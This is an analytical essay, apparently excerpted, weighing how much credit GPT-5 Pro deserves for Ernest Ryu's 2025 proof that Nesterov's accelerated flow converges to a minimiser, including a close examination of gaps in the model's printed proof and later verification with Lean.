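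Ryu was a professor at UCLA when he announced the proof and when OpenAI published its feature about him on 24 November 2025. Ten weeks later, OpenAI Academy reported that he had joined the company's synthetic data team, mainly to make its models better at mathematics. He and Bubeck were therefore colleagues by the time of the podcast in April. Kim et al. nevertheless give his affiliation as UCLA in their August 2026 paper.

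These ties do not affect whether the theorem is true, because any mathematician can check the proof. Ryu also published his ChatGPT logs, as Pfau pointed out, so readers do not have to rely only on his description of how he found the proof.

OpenAI had a product to promote, which matters particularly for claims that depend on Ryu's memory or judgement. The 40 hours of failed attempts, the three-to-ten-fold speed-up and the guess that the problem might have taken him a month all appear in material that OpenAI produced. OpenAI Academy introduces him as one of more than a million people who use ChatGPT each week for advanced science and mathematics.

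Ryu's statement on the podcast that AI had solved the problem also came after he joined the company. His new job may have influenced his view, or he may have become more confident as he watched the models improve. Jang and Ryu's paper was already public before he joined, and their estimate of how often ChatGPT was wrong does not make the product look good.

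## What the disagreement turns on

The disagreement is about how much credit ChatGPT deserves, since nobody disputes the theorem itself. That depends on whether the result was new, how hard it was to find, whether ChatGPT needed Ryu, and how carefully he checked its work. There is good evidence that the result was new. The evidence that ChatGPT could have managed without Ryu is weaker than it looks, because the proof offered as an example contains a mistake.

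### Whether the result was new

The LessWrong sceptic was suspicious because Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen had a similar result within days. They had read Ryu's post of 21 October and built on it. Their abstract credits Ryu, assisted by ChatGPT, with the result for the Nesterov ODE and presents their own theorem as the algorithmic case. Their speed shows that the NAG result was easy to prove once the ODE was settled, not that they could already prove the ODE result.

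They would also probably have known of any older proof. They say their theorem confirms a conjecture that Hedy Attouch and co-authors made a decade earlier, and Boţ and Nguyen had written a paper with Attouch on Nesterov's dynamics in 2025. This is better evidence of novelty than Weil had for the Erdős problems.

For NAG, the two groups finished at almost the same time. Jang and Ryu write that Boţ and colleagues had worked independently of Ryu's NAG announcement of 24 October. Boţ and colleagues posted their preprint slightly before Jang and Ryu posted theirs. The two papers' accounts are compatible. In *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, Ryu (2026) credits all five mathematicians together with proving convergence.

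The theorems of Jang and Ryu and those of Boţ and colleagues overlap only partly. Pavlovik's *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Methods in the affine-quadratic case* credits Jang and Ryu with proving convergence for the ODE and NAG in finite dimensions, and Boţ and colleagues with proving it for NAG and its extension FISTA in infinite-dimensional spaces. The infinite-dimensional result is for weak convergence, meaning that the position settles along every fixed direction but its distance from the limit need not shrink to zero. Jang and Ryu also prove point convergence for the optimized gradient method, a modern variant of NAG with a guarantee twice as good. Neither group can say in general which minimiser the method will reach.

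The last step of Jang and Ryu's written proof for NAG also depends on a lemma that Boţ and three other colleagues posted in May 2025. Specialists therefore had that step five months before Ryu's announcement, and they had known the energy function for the ODE since 2014. But they lacked the idea of subtracting the energies measured from two different minimisers.

### How hard it was to find

Jang and Ryu call the ODE proof "quite simple in hindsight" and say human researchers could certainly have found it without AI. But they argue that the subtraction was not obvious, because Ryu and several other researchers had tried the problem and missed it.

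They also suggest a reason. Above r = 3, mathematicians had proved convergence by showing that two integrals are finite:

∫ t·(f(X) − f*) dt and ∫ t·‖X′‖² dt.

Much of the work on r = 3 involved trying to extend that method. In their paper, Jang and Ryu could only conjecture that the integrals might be infinite even when the trajectory converges, in which case the method would not have worked.

Ryu confirmed the conjecture in April 2026 with an example in the plane. He credits all the proofs to an internal OpenAI model and describes his own role as digesting them and making the write-up clearer.

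The example is a bowl that looks almost like a cone near its lowest point, with the tip rounded just enough for the slope to vanish there. An extra wall on one side gives the ball a sideways push, so it circles the bottom instead of rolling straight through. Close to the bottom, the bowl is perfectly round, and friction reduces the ball's angular momentum in proportion to 1/t³. If ρ is the ball's distance from the lowest point, its sideways speed is therefore

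κ/(t³ρ),

where κ is a positive constant. Ryu shows that ρ is at most a constant times (log t)/t². The sideways speed is then at least a constant times 1/(t log t), and the integral of 1/(t log t) is infinite. The ball travels an infinite distance while still converging to the lowest point.

The integral of 1/(t log t) grows without bound, but extremely slowly, increasing by only about 4.6 between t = 10 and t = 10¹⁰⁰. The ball's height gives the same result, because the gap f(X) − f* is at least a constant times 1/(t² log t), so multiplying it by t and integrating gives infinity. A short calculation with the ball's speed shows that the second integral is infinite too.

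Ryu concludes that the earlier attempts were "pursuing an unviable path". That is slightly too strong for NAG, because his bowl-shaped function is not L-smooth. Near its lowest point, the slope changes faster than any fixed L allows, so the integrals could still be finite for every L-smooth function. But the old method cannot work for differentiable convex functions in general, which is the setting of the ODE theorem. This helps explain how experts could miss a one-page proof, since they had a method that worked for every r above 3 and kept trying to extend it slightly.

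This kind of problem suited ChatGPT because the hard part was finding another approach. The model could generate many approaches quickly, and Ryu could discard the bad ones.

Ryu also made the problem easier by starting with the ODE, a continuous-time model of NAG. Jang and Ryu think that, once they had a proof for the ODE, they could have proved the NAG theorem without AI in one or two days. GPT-5 and later versions failed when asked to prove the NAG theorem directly, though Jang and Ryu do not say how many times they tried. They attribute much of the success to the continuous-time model and doubt that anyone would have found the solution without it. Starting with such a model was standard practice in the field, so human mathematicians deserve the credit for this part of the success.

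Ryu's result was modest compared with AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He added, as Quanta Magazine reports, "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." If Gowers counted Ryu's proof as AI-generated, which he may not have, he ranked it far below the disproof.

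### Whether the model could have done it alone

The best evidence for the model's independence comes from an experiment after the announcement. The computer scientist James R. Lee sent Jang and Ryu a single prompt that they say was enough to get a complete and correct proof of the ODE theorem from GPT-5 Pro. Jang and Ryu tried it in October 2025 and report getting a correct proof on the third attempt.

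In the prompt, Lee states the problem, asks the model to show that X(t) converges to a minimiser and tells it not to search the web. Lee also tells the model to prove that there is only one cluster point, and suggests "considering pairs of possible cluster points" and analysing what happens to them as the ball moves. Jang and Ryu see only that last suggestion as a possible hint, and call it quite mild.

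The prompt gave a bigger hint than that. They themselves identify the crucial step as comparing the energies measured from two possible cluster points, and the prompt tells the model to look at pairs. It also tells the model that the theorem is true, which nobody knew before 21 October. Until then, a researcher might reasonably have spent days looking for a counterexample.

Two amateur users of AI, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, later found that such framing matters. When they told GPT-5.2 that nobody knew the answer to an Erdős problem, it made little progress. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they had more success by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

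Later reruns add little evidence. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5 Pro from public use by the time Jang and Ryu revised their paper. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, found an earlier version of the paper when it could search the web. It solved the problem again without searching, but the published solution might have been in its training data. The October run is the cleaner test because the solution was only days old at the time.

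Jang and Ryu print that run in full in an appendix. It has a serious gap. For a minimiser z, the model defines

F_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ‖X − z + (t/2)X′‖² + (t²/4)‖X′‖² − ∫ s·(f(X(s)) − f*) ds,

with the integral running from a fixed starting time t₀ to t. It correctly shows that F_z falls at a rate of at least t‖X′‖². It then states that F_z is bounded below, which would mean that F_z settles at a limit and that ∫ t‖X′‖² dt is finite.

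The model's output contains no justification for the lower bound. The first three terms of F_z cannot be negative, but the last one subtracts an integral that may grow without bound. If it does, F_z goes to minus infinity, because the other terms stay bounded. This is one of the two integrals that made the older method fail at r = 3. Jang and Ryu conjecture in their introduction that both can be infinite, but in their appendix they present as correct a proof that one of them is always finite.

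Ryu's example from April 2026 shows that the step is false as well as unjustified. His bowl meets every condition in Lee's prompt, and both integrals are infinite for it. Ryu does not mention the printed run, but his result contradicts it. The model wrote that one usually assumes the slope changes at a bounded rate in each region, which would exclude Ryu's bowl. But it added that its argument needed only convexity and a solution with continuous acceleration, and Ryu's example has both. Even if the extra assumption is granted, the model did not prove the lower bound.

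A second mistake comes later, in the model's search for moments when the ball is close to a cluster point and t‖X′‖ is close to zero. The argument there is that whenever t‖X′‖ is above some number ε, t‖X′‖² must be at least ε². But if ε = 0.1, t = 100 and the speed ‖X′‖ is 0.002, then t‖X′‖ is 0.2, which is above ε, while t‖X′‖² is 0.0004, far below ε² = 0.01. The condition t‖X′‖ > ε gives only the weaker bound t‖X′‖² > ε²/t.

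The published proof repairs both mistakes. It subtracts F_b from F_a for two possible cluster points a and b. The troublesome integral doesn't depend on a or b, so it cancels, leaving half the difference between the published energies, E_a − E_b. Those energies never increase and cannot fall below zero, so their difference converges without any assumption about the integral. The linear equation t·D′ + 2D = H then gives convergence as before, without relying on moments when the ball is moving slowly. The proof also uses these energies to bound the trajectory, where the model had used F_z.

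The main theorem is unaffected, and the model found the decisive idea in this run. But it had a hint towards that idea, and its argument still needed an expert to repair it. None of the three attempts Jang and Ryu report gave a complete proof by a strict standard. They do not print Lee's answer, which may have been better. The experiment supports crediting ChatGPT with more than routine help, but it does not show that Ryu was unnecessary.

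### Whether the checking was good enough

Jang and Ryu had already missed a more damaging error in the first version of their paper. That version also claimed partial results towards point convergence for r from 1 up to 3, where the friction is weaker than in the case that matches NAG. They later found the error, which "fully invalidates the argument", and withdrew the claim. They now describe the question for this range as completely open, without even partial results.

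They blame themselves for not checking the model's argument carefully. It was not their main result, so they gave it less scrutiny, and it looked like a plausible extension of the proof for r = 3. They warn that even experienced researchers can overlook gaps in what a model writes.

This makes Ryu look less reliable as a verifier, though less so for the main theorem than for the rest of the paper. He had checked the theorem's proof several times and had a student verify it, and it is short enough for other specialists to follow every step. Boţ and colleagues read it closely enough to build on it, and Bauschke and Moursi wrote their own exposition of the NAG version. The withdrawn claim and the printed run got less attention, and both contained errors that Jang and Ryu missed at first.

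Journal review was meant to be a further check. Jang and Ryu's revised version is marked "Submitted to the editors" with no date filled in, and Ryu still cited the paper as a preprint in April 2026. OpenAI had expected the review to take until at least November 2026.

By August 2026, Ryu was using stricter checks in AutoOPT. After Lean accepts every step of a model's proof, a separate program confirms which statement Lean has proved and under which assumptions. The human authors then check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in their paper. Lean would have stopped the printed run at its first mistake, because it would not have accepted the lower bound on F_z without a proof.

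Lean cannot do all the checking. Kim and colleagues warn that a formal theorem may be weaker than the one in the paper, or that its proof may contain placeholders for missing steps. They want authors to label each claim as verified by people, by Lean or only by a language model, as supported by numerical evidence, or as a conjecture. Such labels would have helped readers of the first version of Jang and Ryu's paper, which presented the claim for r below 3 in the same way as the theorem for r = 3. AutoOPT's Lean proofs cover two new results about other algorithms, not the 2025 theorem.

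### What later AI proofs settled

During 2026, models proved much harder theorems with much less human help. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. An internal model produced the arguments for about $2,000 at the company's prices, then formalised each one in Lean. In optimisation, Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro closed a gap, open since 1996, concerning how many function values an algorithm needs when it cannot measure slopes. They also report that an AI agent, writing directly in Lean, proved a better convergence rate for a method that minimises over some variables while maximising over others. AI can clearly contribute to new mathematics, but these proofs came from later models, often with far less guidance, so they don't show how much of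 the 2025 proof was due to GPT-5 Pro and how much to Ryu.
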